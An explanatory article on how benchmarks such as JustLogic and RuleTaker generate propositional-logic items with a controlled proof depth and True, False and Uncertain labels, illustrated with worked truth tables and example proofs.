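# Measuring deductive reasoning in language models with controlled proof depth and True, False and Uncertain answers

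## Deciding whether premises settle a statement

In deductive reasoning, the conclusion must be true if the starting assumptions are true. Researchers often test how well language models, such as those behind chatbots, do this with simple questions. Each question gives the model a few sentences to take as true, called the premises, and another statement, called the query. The model must say whether the premises make the query true, make it false, or leave it uncertain. A computer program writes the questions from formal logic, so researchers can set in advance the correct answer and the amount of inference required.

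*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 7,000 such items, gives an example with three premises. The first is that either relics are artifacts or dogs are capable of barking. The second is that if relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus, and the third is that if dogs are capable of barking, then fertilizers contain phosphorus. The query is "Fertilizers contain phosphorus", and the answer is True because the statement follows from the premises. Without the third premise, the right answer would be Uncertain, even though fertilizers do often contain phosphorus.

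### Statements and the words that join them

This example uses propositional logic, which takes whole statements as its smallest units and studies how words like "not", "or" and "if" combine them. A statement, or proposition, is a declarative sentence that can be true or false. Propositional logic does not analyze the structure inside a statement, so a single letter can stand for each one. Here p stands for "relics are artifacts", q for "dogs are capable of barking", and r for "fertilizers contain phosphorus".

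Negation, written ¬p, is true when p is false and false when p is true. A disjunction, p ∨ q, is true when at least one of p and q is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic*, this is the inclusive "or", which allows both to be true, while everyday English often uses the exclusive one (a parent who offers a child the robot or the truck does not mean both). The difference can change an answer. Given "p or q" and "p", q must be false if "or" is exclusive, but it could be true or false if "or" is inclusive.

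The conditional, p → q, is false only when p is true and q is false. It is therefore true whenever p is false, and p and q need not be related. English speakers usually expect some connection between the two, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute over whether a conditional needs one back to the ancient philosopher Diodorus Cronus and his pupil Philo. The definition without this requirement is convenient for test writers because it lets them write conditionals that link unrelated subjects, such as relics and fertilizer.

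### Entailment and the three labels

A truth assignment makes each letter in the premises and the statement either true or false, so n letters have 2ⁿ truth assignments. Premises entail a statement when the statement is true under every truth assignment that makes all the premises true. The University of Strathclyde's *Entailment*, a page of notes for a logic course, defines the word the same way. An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, even if the premises are false in the real world.

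The three labels follow directly. Write P for the premises, Q for the query and ⊨ for "entails":

- True: P ⊨ Q.
- False: P ⊨ ¬Q.
- Uncertain: neither P ⊨ Q nor P ⊨ ¬Q.

Some datasets call the third label Unknown instead of Uncertain. The open-world assumption leaves a statement undecided when the premises neither prove nor disprove it, while the closed-world assumption treats any statement they do not prove as false.

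For the fertilizer item there are three letters, so eight truth assignments cover every case.

| Row | p | q | r | p ∨ q | p → r | q → r | All premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T | T | T | yes |
| 2 | T | T | F | T | F | F | no |
| 3 | T | F | T | T | T | T | yes |
| 4 | T | F | F | T | F | T | no |
| 5 | F | T | T | T | T | T | yes |
| 6 | F | T | F | T | T | F | no |
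| 7 | F | F | T | F | T | T | no |
| 8 | F | F | F | F | T | T | no |

All three premises are true only in rows 1, 3 and 5, and r is true in each of them. The premises therefore entail r, so the query r gets the label True and the query ¬r gets the label False. Without the last premise, q → r, the remaining two are also true in row 6. Since r is false in row 6 but true in rows 1, 3 and 5, the remaining premises entail neither r nor ¬r, and both queries become Uncertain.

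Uncertain means that the premises entail neither the statement nor its negation. It is not a third truth value, since r is either true or false in every row, and it is not a probability. The statement r is true in three of the four rows that fit the shortened premises, but the answer is still Uncertain because r is false in the other. The instructions that Chen and colleagues give to models define Uncertain a little loosely, as the case where the premises "neither support nor contradict" the statement. In ordinary English, "p or q" does lend p some support, even though it does not entail p. The same paper elsewhere states the task exactly, in terms of entailment, and that is the definition to use.

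Adding a premise can rule out rows of the table but never restore them. A True or False label therefore stays the same when a test writer adds irrelevant sentences (distractors), provided they don't contradict the existing premises. An Uncertain label can change, because one more sentence may rule out every remaining row where the statement is true, or every one where it is false.

### Seven forms of argument

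A truth table can settle any question in propositional logic, but its number of rows doubles with each new sentence letter, so an item with twenty different sentences would need more than a million rows. People who reason by hand instead chain small, obviously valid steps into a proof. An argument form is a pattern for one such step, and Chen and colleagues build every JustLogic proof from a set of seven argument forms.

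| Argument form | In symbols | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | p → q; p; so q | If the kettle is on, the kitchen is warm. The kettle is on. So the kitchen is warm. |
| Modus tollens | p → q; ¬q; so ¬p | If the kettle is on, the kitchen is warm. The kitchen is not warm. So the kettle is not on. |
| Hypothetical syllogism | p → q; q → r; so p → r | If the kettle is on, the kitchen is warm. If the kitchen is warm, the cat is asleep. So if the kettle is on, the cat is asleep. |
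| Disjunctive syllogism | p ∨ q; ¬p; so q | Either the cat is asleep or it is outside. It is not asleep. So it is outside. |
| Reductio ad absurdum | p → q; p → ¬q; so ¬p | If Anna is at work, her car is gone. If Anna is at work, her car is not gone. So Anna is not at work. |
| Constructive dilemma | p ∨ q; p → r; q → s; so r ∨ s | Either it is Monday or it is Tuesday. If it is Monday, the museum is shut. If it is Tuesday, the library is shut. So either the museum or the library is shut. |
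| Disjunction elimination | p ∨ q; p → r; q → r; so r | Either it is Monday or it is Tuesday. If it is Monday, the museum is shut. If it is Tuesday, the museum is shut. So the museum is shut. |

The fertilizer item is a single disjunction elimination. Of the other forms, modus ponens, modus tollens and a version of disjunctive syllogism are among the basic patterns that the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus listed in the third century BCE. The two premises of the reductio ad absurdum are consistent, though they seem to contradict each other. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so both premises are true if Anna is not at work. The conclusion follows because they can't both be true if she is.

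A small change to a valid argument form can make it invalid. If an item gives p → q and q, instead of p → q and p, nothing follows about p. A model that answers True for p has treated the invalid form as if it were the valid one it resembles.

JustLogic's seven rules of inference are a selection from a larger set. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine rules from a standard textbook by Irving Copi, and JustLogic includes five of them. Three of the four missing rules involve the word "and", which the benchmark's main version does not use to build sentences.

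### Why the premises must not contradict each other

Suppose an item added a fourth premise to the fertilizer example, "fertilizers do not contain phosphorus". Rows 1, 3 and 5 were the only ones that made the first three premises true, and r is true in all of them, so no row now makes all four premises true. The definition of entailment asks whether the query is true in every row that makes the premises true. With no such rows, the answer is yes for any query at all. The premises entail r and they entail ¬r, as well as that the moon is made of cheese. Logicians call this explosion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes it as the orthodox view, shared by classical logic and most of its standard rivals. (Paraconsistent logics reject it.)

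Contradictory premises would make a three-label test useless, since every query would be both True and False. Even a careful reader could miss the contradiction. In the four-premise example, any three of the premises can be true together, and the contradiction appears only when all four are present. A generator that combines premises at random could easily produce such a set, so its output needs to be checked. Chen and colleagues ran truth tables over all 7,000 JustLogic items and found that the premises of each one can all be true at once.

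### Why researchers generate the items

Several benchmarks instead use questions that people have written. LogiQA 2.0 takes its questions from the Chinese civil service exam, and FOLIO draws on Wikipedia pages. These questions read more like real arguments than most generated text does. But people tend to write questions whose answers agree with the facts, so a good score may reflect general knowledge as much as deduction. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the LogiQA 2.0 questions without the passages they depend on, it still got 52.1% right, where guessing would get 25%.

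A program that generates an item also labels it based on how it built the argument, so nobody has to judge the answer afterwards, and a truth table can check the program's work. Generating items also makes their difficulty adjustable, unlike that of a collection of exam questions. JustLogic has 1,000 items at each proof size from 1 to 7, where proof size is the total number of argument forms in the proof. The same program later generated items up to size 11.

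Test questions that appear online can leak into the text that models learn from, and a high score may then reflect memory. The owner of a generator can respond by producing a new test set of similar difficulty. But the JustLogic generator is public, so a developer could train a model on unlimited output from it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new test set would not prevent this.

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) began this line of work by training transformers, the kind of neural network that underlies today's language models, on randomly generated facts and rules in simple English. It called the trained models RuleTakers, a name now also used for the dataset. The dataset had two answers, true and false, under a closed-world assumption, and excluded inconsistent sets of rules. The best models reached 99% accuracy. The logic was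 not purely propositional, since a rule such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind" applies to anyone. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020, revised in 2021) had a model write out its proofs and added an open-world version of the data with Unknown as a third answer. One of its systems applies the three-label definition directly: it derives everything it can from the premises, looks for the query among the results, then looks for its negation, and answers Unknown if it finds neither. *JustLogic* (2025) dropped the rules about "someone", added disjunction, and tested general-purpose models instead of training new ones for the task. Its latest revision adds OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an analysis of shortcuts in the test, which are surface features that predict the label without any inference.

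### What the task leaves out

Propositional logic cannot capture many valid arguments because it treats each simple sentence as a single unit. For example, "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" together imply "Socrates is mortal", but the argument depends on the words "all", "man" and "Socrates" inside the sentences. Replacing each sentence with a letter makes the premises p and q and the query r, so the label is Uncertain. Chen and colleagues state that their benchmark excludes reasoning with quantifiers like "all" and "some", reasoning about relations, conclusions that later information can overturn, and anything that needs knowledge of the world. They ask readers not to take accuracy on it as a measure of general reasoning ability.

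A test built on entailment is stricter than ordinary reading, even within deduction. Most people would conclude from "Buildings have roofs" that their house has a roof. Clark and colleagues use this example to show the difference, because the conclusion does not strictly follow without the premise that houses are buildings.

A generator also produces only the kinds of problem that its designers built into it. The RuleTaker model with the deepest training examples scored 99.2% on its own test data but 76.7% on the largest of four hand-written sets of rules about electrical circuits. A model trained on much shallower examples scored 97.5% on the same set. Clark and colleagues found that most of the failures were on a type of question that was very rare in the synthetic data, and suggested that this rarity was the cause. They also left open whether a transformer that gives the same answers as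 a formal reasoner is "reasoning".

The underlying problem is easy for a conventional computer program. Propositional logic is decidable, which means that a mechanical procedure, the truth table, always gives the right answer if it has enough time. A language model has to work out the answer from English sentences, with no guarantee that it follows any such procedure. Chen and colleagues expect models to reach 100% on their benchmark eventually, and compare this to a calculator doing arithmetic.

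## Generating proofs of a chosen depth

A program can generate items that take a chosen number of inference steps, such as five, in two main ways. Forward generation starts with random premises, works out everything that follows from them, and keeps the conclusions that took five steps to reach. Backward generation starts with a conclusion and adds premises that would prove it, one step at a time, until the proof has five steps. RuleTaker uses forward generation and JustLogic uses backward generation. They also count steps differently, so five-step items from the two datasets may require different amounts of inference. Both methods produce queries that the premises prove or disprove, so Uncertain items need a further procedure.

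### Working forward from random premises

RuleTaker items consist of facts, such as "Bob is big", and rules, such as "Big people are rough". The program that Clark and colleagues wrote goes through five stages:

1. It picks a few names and attributes from larger pools. The vocabulary is small so that the same words recur, since a rule about rough people does nothing if nobody is rough.
2. It writes up to 16 random facts and up to nine random rules. Each rule has one or two conditions and a conclusion.
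3. It applies the rules in layers. Layer 1 holds whatever the rules yield from the facts, layer 2 holds whatever they yield once layer 1 is available, and so on until nothing new appears. If a contradiction turns up, the program discards the whole set.
4. It checks how far the inference went. If the dataset calls for depth 3 and the last new conclusion appeared in layer 2, the program throws the set away and starts again.
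5. It selects a true query at each depth, from 0 (a fact that the premises state outright) up to the target, and makes a false query for each by negating a conclusion from the same depth.

One published example has four people and four rules. Alan is blue, rough and young; Bob is big and round; Charlie is big, blue and green; Dave is green and rough. The rules are that big people are rough, anyone young and round is kind, anyone round and big is blue, and all rough people are green.

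| Layer | New conclusions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bob is rough. Bob is blue. Charlie is rough. Alan is green. |
| 2 | Bob is green. |
| 3 | none |

"Bob is green" therefore has depth 2. "Charlie is green" can be derived from "Charlie is big" in the same two steps, but it is also one of the given facts. Its depth is 0, because RuleTaker defines the depth of a provable query as the depth of its shallowest proof. The program can apply this definition because it finds everything the premises prove, including by alternative routes, and then labels the query, instead of planning a proof in advance.

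Generating rules at random is wasteful because they seldom form long chains. RuleTaker's deepest test set has 6,299 questions at depth 0 and only 2,003 at depth 5. More sampling can even out these counts. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses if-then rules with one to three conditions, and its generator rejects surplus items until it has 50,000 training items for every combination of depth and label.

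In *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) object that a method like RuleTaker's cannot control the depth of a proof or the number of premises it starts from. For depth this seems too strong, since discarding shallow sets does control it. But discarding sets becomes inefficient when a researcher wants to fix several things at once, such as a depth of 5, exactly nine premises and two uses of modus tollens. Their stronger objection is that an external solver finds the proofs, so the researcher cannot choose which argument forms appear in them.

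### Working backward from a conclusion

JustLogic's program takes as input the number of argument forms to use and starts by generating the final conclusion at random. The conclusion is a plain statement with probability 0.8, a conditional with probability 0.1 and a disjunction with probability 0.1, and the program negates it with probability 0.3. The conclusion is therefore a plain statement without a "not" 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). The program then picks, with equal probability, one of the argument forms that can yield a conclusion of that type. The premises of that form make up the first layer.

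The program enlarges the proof one layer at a time. Let D be the target number of argument forms, d the number used so far, and |P| the number of premises in the newest layer. At each step, the program draws a whole number k uniformly from 1 to the smaller of D − d and |P|. It picks k of the newest premises at random and turns each into a sub-conclusion supported by a randomly chosen argument form. The premises of these new forms become the newest layer. The program stops when d reaches D. The item's text contains only the premises that never became sub-conclusions, so the model has to derive the sub-conclusions itself.

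Here is a hand-built proof of size 3, where p means "the bridge is open", q means "the ferry is running", r means "the harbor is busy" and s means "the road is busy".

The first draw gives the plain conclusion r and the form modus ponens, which needs q → r and q. That is one form, with two to go. The newest layer has two premises, so k is 1 or 2 with equal chances. Say it is 1, and the program picks q. It draws disjunctive syllogism to support q, which needs p ∨ q and ¬p. Now only one form is missing, so k has to be 1. The program picks ¬p and draws modus tollens, which needs p → s and ¬s. The proof has its three forms:

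```
r                     modus ponens
├─ q → r              premise
└─ q                  disjunctive syllogism
   ├─ p ∨ q           premise
   └─ ¬p              modus tollens
      ├─ p → s        premise
      └─ ¬s           premise
```

The item has four premises: if the ferry is running, the harbor is busy; either the bridge is open or the ferry is running; if the bridge is open, the road is busy; the road is not busy. The query "The harbor is busy" is True, and its negation is False. A reader solves it from the bottom of the diagram upward. Since the road is not busy, the bridge is not open. The ferry must therefore be running, so the harbor is busy.

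Backward generation hits the target size on the first attempt, with nothing to discard. The equal chances in each draw do not make the seven forms equally common, though. A hypothetical syllogism always yields a conditional and a constructive dilemma always yields a disjunction, while most conclusions are plain statements. Across the 7,000 items Chen and colleagues count 2,159 hypothetical syllogisms and 681 constructive dilemmas, against roughly 5,000 of each of the other five forms. (They give the total as 27,000, but their counts add up to 28,000, which is also what 1,000 items at each size from 1 to 7 should produce.)

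A generator can also combine the two directions. FLD, which Morishita and colleagues built for first-order logic, starts from a single step and extends it at both ends. To go forward, it uses the current conclusion as a premise of a new step and repeats this until the proof is as deep as required. To go backward, it picks a premise at random and adds a step that proves it, which gives the proof more branches. Unlike RuleTaker's forward inference, both operations extend a specific proof that the program is building, and the user supplies the list of permitted rules.

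### What the word "depth" counts

In the ferry example, k could have been 2 at the second draw. Both q → r and q would then have become sub-conclusions. With t for "the tugboats are out", one possible result is:

```
r                     modus ponens
├─ q → r              hypothetical syllogism
│  ├─ q → t           premise
│  └─ t → r           premise
└─ q                  disjunctive syllogism
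   ├─ p ∨ q           premise
   └─ ¬p              premise
```

Like the first proof, this one has three argument forms and four premises, so its proof size is also 3. But its longest chain is only 2, because the hypothetical syllogism and the disjunctive syllogism don't depend on each other. The first proof's longest chain is 3, because each step after the first uses the result of the previous one.

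JustLogic labels its items by proof size, and for large proofs the two measures come far apart. Chen and colleagues recovered the longest chain of all 7,000 items from the stored proofs:

| Proof size | Items whose longest chain equals the proof size | Mean longest chain | Range of longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 51.3% | 2.51 | 2–3 |
| 4 | 21.7% | 3.14 | 2–4 |
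| 5 | 8.8% | 3.74 | 3–5 |
| 6 | 4.8% | 4.23 | 3–6 |
| 7 | 2.1% | 4.67 | 3–7 |

At proof size 7, only 21 of the 1,000 items (2.1%) are real seven-step chains. Over the whole dataset, 58.8% of items have a chain shorter than their proof size.

These figures follow almost directly from the way the program draws k. Each round adds one layer, and the longest chain equals the number of layers, so a seven-step chain requires k = 1 every time. The chance of drawing k = 1 is one half when the newest layer has two premises and one third when it has three. Near the end, the limit D − d raises the chance to one half if two forms are missing, whatever the number of premises, and to one if only one form is missing. About a fifth of the forms in JustLogic have three premises, and multiplying the chances with that mix gives about a 2.4% chance of a seven-step chain, close to the 2.1% in the data. At size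 3, the same calculation gives exactly one half for a three-step chain, and the observed share is 51.3%.

Reading "size 7" as "seven steps in a row" is wrong for nearly every item. Proof size and chain length have a Pearson correlation of 0.888, so proof size accounts for about 79% of the variation in chain length. Much of this comes from comparing very small proofs with large ones.

The better measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. Chen and colleagues prefer proof size because every additional form, wherever it sits in the proof, adds premises and dependencies that a model has to process. This makes sense for a model that writes out its reasoning, since it has to work through all seven steps in some order. The longest chain better shows how many steps must be done in sequence. A reasoner that could handle separate branches at the same time would need only as many rounds as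 there are steps in the longest chain. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* uses a similar measure, defining the depth of a provable query as the layer at which forward inference first reaches it.

A third method, used in *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), sets the length and breadth of a proof separately. It uses monadic first-order logic, which has "every" and "some" but allows only predicates about one thing at a time ("is a student", never "is taller than"). Given a depth D and a width W, the algorithm first writes a chain of D rules, N₀ → N₁, N₁ → N₂ and so on up to N_D. Then, W times, it picks one of the rules at random and adds a new predicate, either to the "if" side with "and" or to the "then" side with "or".

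Take a depth of 2 and a width of 2. The chain is N₀ → N₁ and N₁ → N₂. Suppose the first widening adds N₃ to the "if" side of the second rule, and the second adds N₄ to the "then" side of the first. The rules are now:

- N₀ → (N₁ ∨ N₄)
- (N₁ ∧ N₃) → N₂

Together, the rules entail a single rule, (N₀ ∧ N₃) → (N₂ ∨ N₄). Its "if" side contains every predicate that no rule leads to, and its "then" side contains every predicate that leads to no others. Zheng and colleagues call this the implicit rule, and deriving it requires all the rules in the set. To write a True item, the program states whether some of the implicit rule's predicates hold and asks about the rest. For instance, given that N₃ holds and N₄ does not, "if N₀ then N₂" follows.

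The number of rules stays at D as W increases, because widening replaces a rule with a longer one. A researcher can therefore hold the depth at 10 and raise the width from 5 to 20, which JustLogic's single size setting does not allow. QMFOLBench, the benchmark made with this algorithm, uses depths and widths of 5, 10, 15 and 20, with 180 items for each of the 16 combinations.

Its depth can still be lower than the number of inference steps. In the small example, going from N₀ to N₂ takes three steps, although the depth is 2: one to reach "N₁ or N₄", one to rule out N₄, and one to apply the second rule. An item with depth 20 and width 20 may need far more than 20 applications of JustLogic's argument forms.

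What counts as a single proof step is a matter of convention. JustLogic counts a hypothetical syllogism, from p → q and q → r to p → r, as one step. FLD's default rules are the basic ones of first-order logic, from which every other valid rule follows, so the same inference takes several steps: assume p, derive q, derive r, and conclude p → r. When Chen and colleagues added "and" to their generator, they left out the rules that join two statements into "p and q" and split them again, because each would add a node to the proof without adding what they considered an inference step. That's reasonable, but another designer could count those steps and report larger proofs for the same items. Numbers from two benchmarks are comparable only if someone first translates the items into the same set of rules.

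### When a shorter proof gets in

A backward generator records the length of the proof it builds, but the item may also have a shorter proof. Suppose the first ferry item had a fifth premise, "If the road is not busy, the harbor is busy." The query would then follow in one step by modus ponens, without the premises about the bridge and the ferry. The label and the recorded three-step proof would still be correct, but a model could reach the right answer by valid reasoning in a single step. This can happen whenever a generator reuses statements or adds distractors.

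*Certify What You Plant* (2026) points out that generators that plant a proof do not check which of its steps an item requires. Some steps may be unnecessary even when the proof is valid and the label has been verified. The paper proposes computing the shortest proof and the rule applications that no proof can avoid. In an audit of eight datasets, ProofWriter's stated depths were necessary, but items labeled depth 5 in FLD×2, a successor of FLD, needed only about two specific rule applications. If a model scores as well at depth 5 as at depth 2 on such a dataset, the result may reflect the depth labels more than the model's reasoning ability.

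A simpler check is to remove a premise and see whether the query still follows. If it does, the planted proof contains an unnecessary premise. Chen and colleagues used truth tables to run this check on JustLogic and found that every True item needs all of its premises. The altered ferry item would have failed because two of its five premises are enough to prove the query.

This is good evidence that JustLogic's larger items need more than one step. Each of its seven forms combines two or three statements into one. A proof of size 7 that uses no premise twice starts from at least eight premises, and if all of them are necessary, any proof built from the same forms needs at least four steps to combine them. The recorded size could still be somewhat too large, because a proof can include unnecessary steps even when all its premises are necessary.

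The length of the longest chain depends more on which proof is used. In the second ferry proof, a reader can skip the hypothetical syllogism and reason that the bridge is not open, so the ferry is running, so the tugboats are out, so the harbor is busy. This route uses the same four premises and the same number of forms, but its longest chain has length 3 instead of 2. The chain lengths in the table above therefore describe the proofs that JustLogic's program stored, and a model may well take another route.

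The proof an automated theorem prover supplies may not be the one a person or a model would look for. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines depth as the length of the longest branch in the proof that the prover Vampire recorded. One simple example has a depth of 12. Provers tend to work by contradiction, though, and the paper includes a much simpler direct proof, with eight steps, that can replace a recorded one.

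RuleTaker largely avoids the problem by searching for every proof before it assigns a depth. Its items still contain many sentences that a given query does not need. Clark and colleagues call a sentence critical if every proof of the query uses it, and typically only one to six of an item's 15 to 20 sentences are critical. The rest act as distractors, so none had to be designed separately.

Another solution is to restrict the shape of the proof so that the measures always agree. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) introduces PROLONG, a benchmark of programs in the logic language Prolog. Its proofs are linear chains in which every rule and fact is necessary, so a model can't succeed by finding a few relevant sentences and ignoring the others. Because the chains have no branches, the number of rules applied equals the length of the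 longest chain. The drawback is that every item is the same kind of argument.

### Long proofs that are easy to find

Even if the depth label is accurate and no shorter proof exists, the proof may be very easy to find. In the first ferry item, a program can start from the one fact given, that the road is not busy. It can use this fact to resolve the premise about the bridge, then use that result to resolve the premise about the ferry, and then answer the query, all without guessing. This procedure is called unit propagation, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the input. A computer could therefore complete even a proof a thousand steps deep almost instantly.

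The four premises "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y" contain only two variables, but no single premise determines the value of either variable, so a program has to guess. If it guesses that x is true, the third premise requires y to be true and the fourth requires y to be false. The program then has to backtrack and try x as false, but in that case the first premise requires y to be true and the second requires y to be false. Both guesses fail, so the premises contradict each other.

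The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some truth assignment makes every statement in a set true. Deciding entailment is the same problem in another form, because premises entail a query exactly when no truth assignment makes both the premises and the negation of the query true. In the standard version, 3-SAT, each statement (or clause) joins three letters with "or", and any of the letters may carry a "not". No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem quickly, but many of the problems are easy, and a generator that draws at random may produce mostly easy ones.

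Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, showed that this had happened with RuleTaker. Its sentences can encode any 3-SAT problem. To see how difficult the items were, they converted the dataset to SAT and ran the solver Z3 on it, counting decisions (roughly, the guesses it made after simplifying the problem) and conflicts (the dead ends that made it backtrack). The median for RuleTaker was zero for both. They point out that these counts depend partly on how a particular solver works, but a median of zero leaves little doubt that the typical item was easy.

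Richardson and Sabharwal then deliberately built harder problems, using the ratio of clauses to letters in a random 3-SAT problem. As this ratio rises, there is an abrupt change from almost every problem having a solution to almost none having one. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts the point where both outcomes are equally likely at about 4.267 clauses per letter. Problems near that point tend to be the hardest, in part because the answer is hard to guess from their surface features. Richardson and Sabharwal drew most of their problems from this region and wrote each clause as an English rule. For example, "not A, or not B, or C" becomes "If A and B then C". The median rose to four decisions and four conflicts for problems with 5 to 12 letters, and was 13 of each for those with 20 to 50 letters.

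RuleTaker also contains plain facts and rules with a single condition, which 3-SAT does not. To imitate them, Richardson and Sabharwal let the program draw the same letter more than once within a clause. "A or A or A" is the fact A, and a clause with one repeated letter becomes a rule with one condition. This produced hard items in RuleTaker's style, with only five to seven letters each. T5 and RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary RuleTaker data, scored 97.5% and 98.7% on its usual test but 57.7% and 59.6% on the hard items, where always giving the most common answer would score 50%.

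Computational hardness may not explain the whole drop, because the hard items also come from a different distribution than the training data, and trained models often do badly on unfamiliar material, whatever its difficulty. In a better comparison from the same work, one T5 model trained on problems with 5 to 12 letters was tested on easy and hard problems of equal size. With 30 letters, it got 84.9% of the easy ones right and 72.7% of the hard ones. Hardness therefore lowers accuracy when the number of letters is fixed, but by much less than the drop on the hard RuleTaker items suggests. Training on the hard problems also helped, with a T5 model reaching 88.3% on new ones with 12 letters.

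Solvers and language models can have difficulty with different problems. Unit propagation reliably carries intermediate results through a long argument, but a language model can lose track of them. The experiments with PROLONG found that models failed on linear chains more than ten steps deep, which require very little search. A generator that only adds forced steps therefore tests whether a model can follow a long argument accurately. To test whether a model can find a proof when the next step isn't obvious, the generator has to control hardness as well as depth.

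## Adding Uncertain as a third answer

A generated proof provides two test queries, its conclusion, which is True, and the negation of that conclusion, which is False. The premises neither prove nor disprove most other statements. A closed-world test counts these as False, while an open-world test labels them Uncertain. This third answer makes it possible to measure whether a model can distinguish statements the premises disprove from those they leave undecided, but only if the undecided statements are hard to recognize at a glance.

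### Closed-world and open-world scoring

In a closed-world example from RuleTaker, Bob is big and round, and anyone who is young and round is kind. Nothing states or implies that Bob is young, so "Bob is kind" is labeled False and "Bob is not kind" is labeled True. Clark and colleagues take half of the questions for each set of premises from unproven facts like "Bob is kind". They add "not" to half of those, which keeps the two answers equally common.

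ProofWriter's second version labels both of these queries Unknown. Tafjord and colleagues worked out the answers again under the open-world assumption, and they allowed "not" in facts and in the conclusions of rules. The closed-world version has no use for such sentences, since it already treats whatever lacks a proof as false. (A comparison table by Chen and colleagues lists ProofWriter as closed-world, which is true of only one version.)

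| What the premises prove | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|
| the query | True | True |
| the negation of the query | False | False |
| neither (query without "not") | False | Uncertain |

The closed-world assumption works well for a train timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but it can give strange results in ordinary English. Given only "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", Clark and colleagues' model concludes that the car is not working, because it can't prove that the car has gas. Adding a premise can also change a closed-world answer. "Bob is not kind" goes from True to False if we add that Bob is young, whereas a statement that the premises entail stays True whatever we add.

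With two answers, a model can get full marks by answering True if it finds a proof of the query and False if it doesn't. If the query contains "not", the model can drop the word, do the same search and reverse the answer. It never has to check whether the premises rule anything out. On a test with equal numbers of True, False and Uncertain items, this strategy would get every Uncertain item wrong and score two thirds.

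Results from QMFOLBench show that a two-way score can miss important errors. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode switched off, got 77.1% of the True items and 92.0% of the Unknown items right, but only 11.9% of the False items. It answered Unknown to nearly all the other False items. Its overall accuracy was 60.3%. If the test had asked only whether the premises prove the query, False and Unknown would both have counted as "no", and the same responses would have been about 90% correct, or about 87% with equal weight on the "yes" and "no" items. The model seldom recognized that the premises disproved a query, though it could usually tell that they didn't prove it.

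A third answer also lowers the score expected from guessing from one half to one third, but it doesn't necessarily make a test harder. When Tafjord and colleagues trained the language model T5 on questions up to depth 5, it scored 99.6% on the closed-world test and 99.7% on the open-world one. When they trained it only up to depth 3, it correctly answered 72.9% of the closed-world questions at depth 5 and 93.7% of the open-world ones. The two versions also treat negation differently, so these scores don't isolate the effect of having three answers instead of two.

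Adding a third answer doesn't always force a model to search for a disproof. Half of RuleTaker's premise sets contain no "not". If every simple statement about the people in such a set is true, then all its facts and rules are true as well, so the premises can't disprove a statement like "Bob is kind". In the open-world version, that query can only be True or Unknown, and "Bob is not kind" can only be False or Unknown. A model can answer either query just by checking whether there is a proof that Bob is kind. A test of whether a model can find disproofs needs premises that can rule out statements like "Bob is kind".

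### What justifies each label

A proof of the query justifies True, and a proof of its negation justifies False. Uncertain is justified by two truth assignments that make all the premises true but give the query different values, as in the shortened fertilizer example. Failing to find a proof of the query or its negation isn't enough, since the search may have stopped too early.

Take a chain of four premises:

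- The alarm rings (A).
- If the alarm rings, the dog barks (A → B).
- If the dog barks, the baby wakes (B → C).
- If the baby wakes, the neighbor calls (C → D).

Three uses of modus ponens prove D, "The neighbor calls". Now remove the link B → C. These two assignments both satisfy the three premises that remain:

| Assignment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T |
| 2 | T | T | F | F |

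D is true in the first assignment and false in the second, so the query is Uncertain. If the item also stated that the neighbor does not call, that would rule out the first assignment, and the answer would be False. A closed-world test would give False with or without that statement.

A program can find such a pair by running a SAT solver twice, once on the premises plus the query and once on the premises plus its negation. If both sets can be true, the query is Uncertain. If only the first can be true, the answer is True, and if only the second can, it is False. If neither can, the premises contradict each other. RuleTaker and JustLogic exclude contradictory premises, though a test could give this fourth outcome its own label.

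ProofWriter's Unknown doesn't always meet this standard. Tafjord and colleagues count a fact as true if the premises state it or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are true. Rules therefore run only forward, from conditions to conclusions. One of their examples includes the rule "If something chases the lion then it is big" and the fact "The lion is not big". By modus tollens, the lion does not chase itself, but their list of the example's nine implications omits this conclusion. The query "The lion chases the lion" is Unknown by their definition but False by a truth table, so a model that used modus tollens correctly would be marked wrong. This mismatch can arise only when the premises contain "not", but a query without "not" can be False only when the premises contain "not" too.

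### Constructing undecided queries

Removing a premise that every proof needs is one way to turn a provable query into an undecided one. Clark and colleagues tested their closed-world model by deleting one sentence at a time from the premises of true queries. When every proof needed the deleted sentence, the answer should have changed to False, but the model changed it only 81% of the time. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the model correctly kept its answer over 99% of the time.

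JustLogic, PROLONG and QMFOL use other methods. The table shows each method applied to the alarm chain, where E stands for "the landlord calls" and G for "the doorbell rings".

| Method | Premises | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Query from outside the argument (JustLogic) | A, A → B, B → C, C → D | E |
| Altered fact (PROLONG) | G, A → B, B → C, C → D | D |
| One side of an "or" (QMFOL) | A, A → B, B → C, C → (D ∨ E) | D |
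| Condition asked from its result (QMFOL) | D, A → B, B → C, C → D | A |

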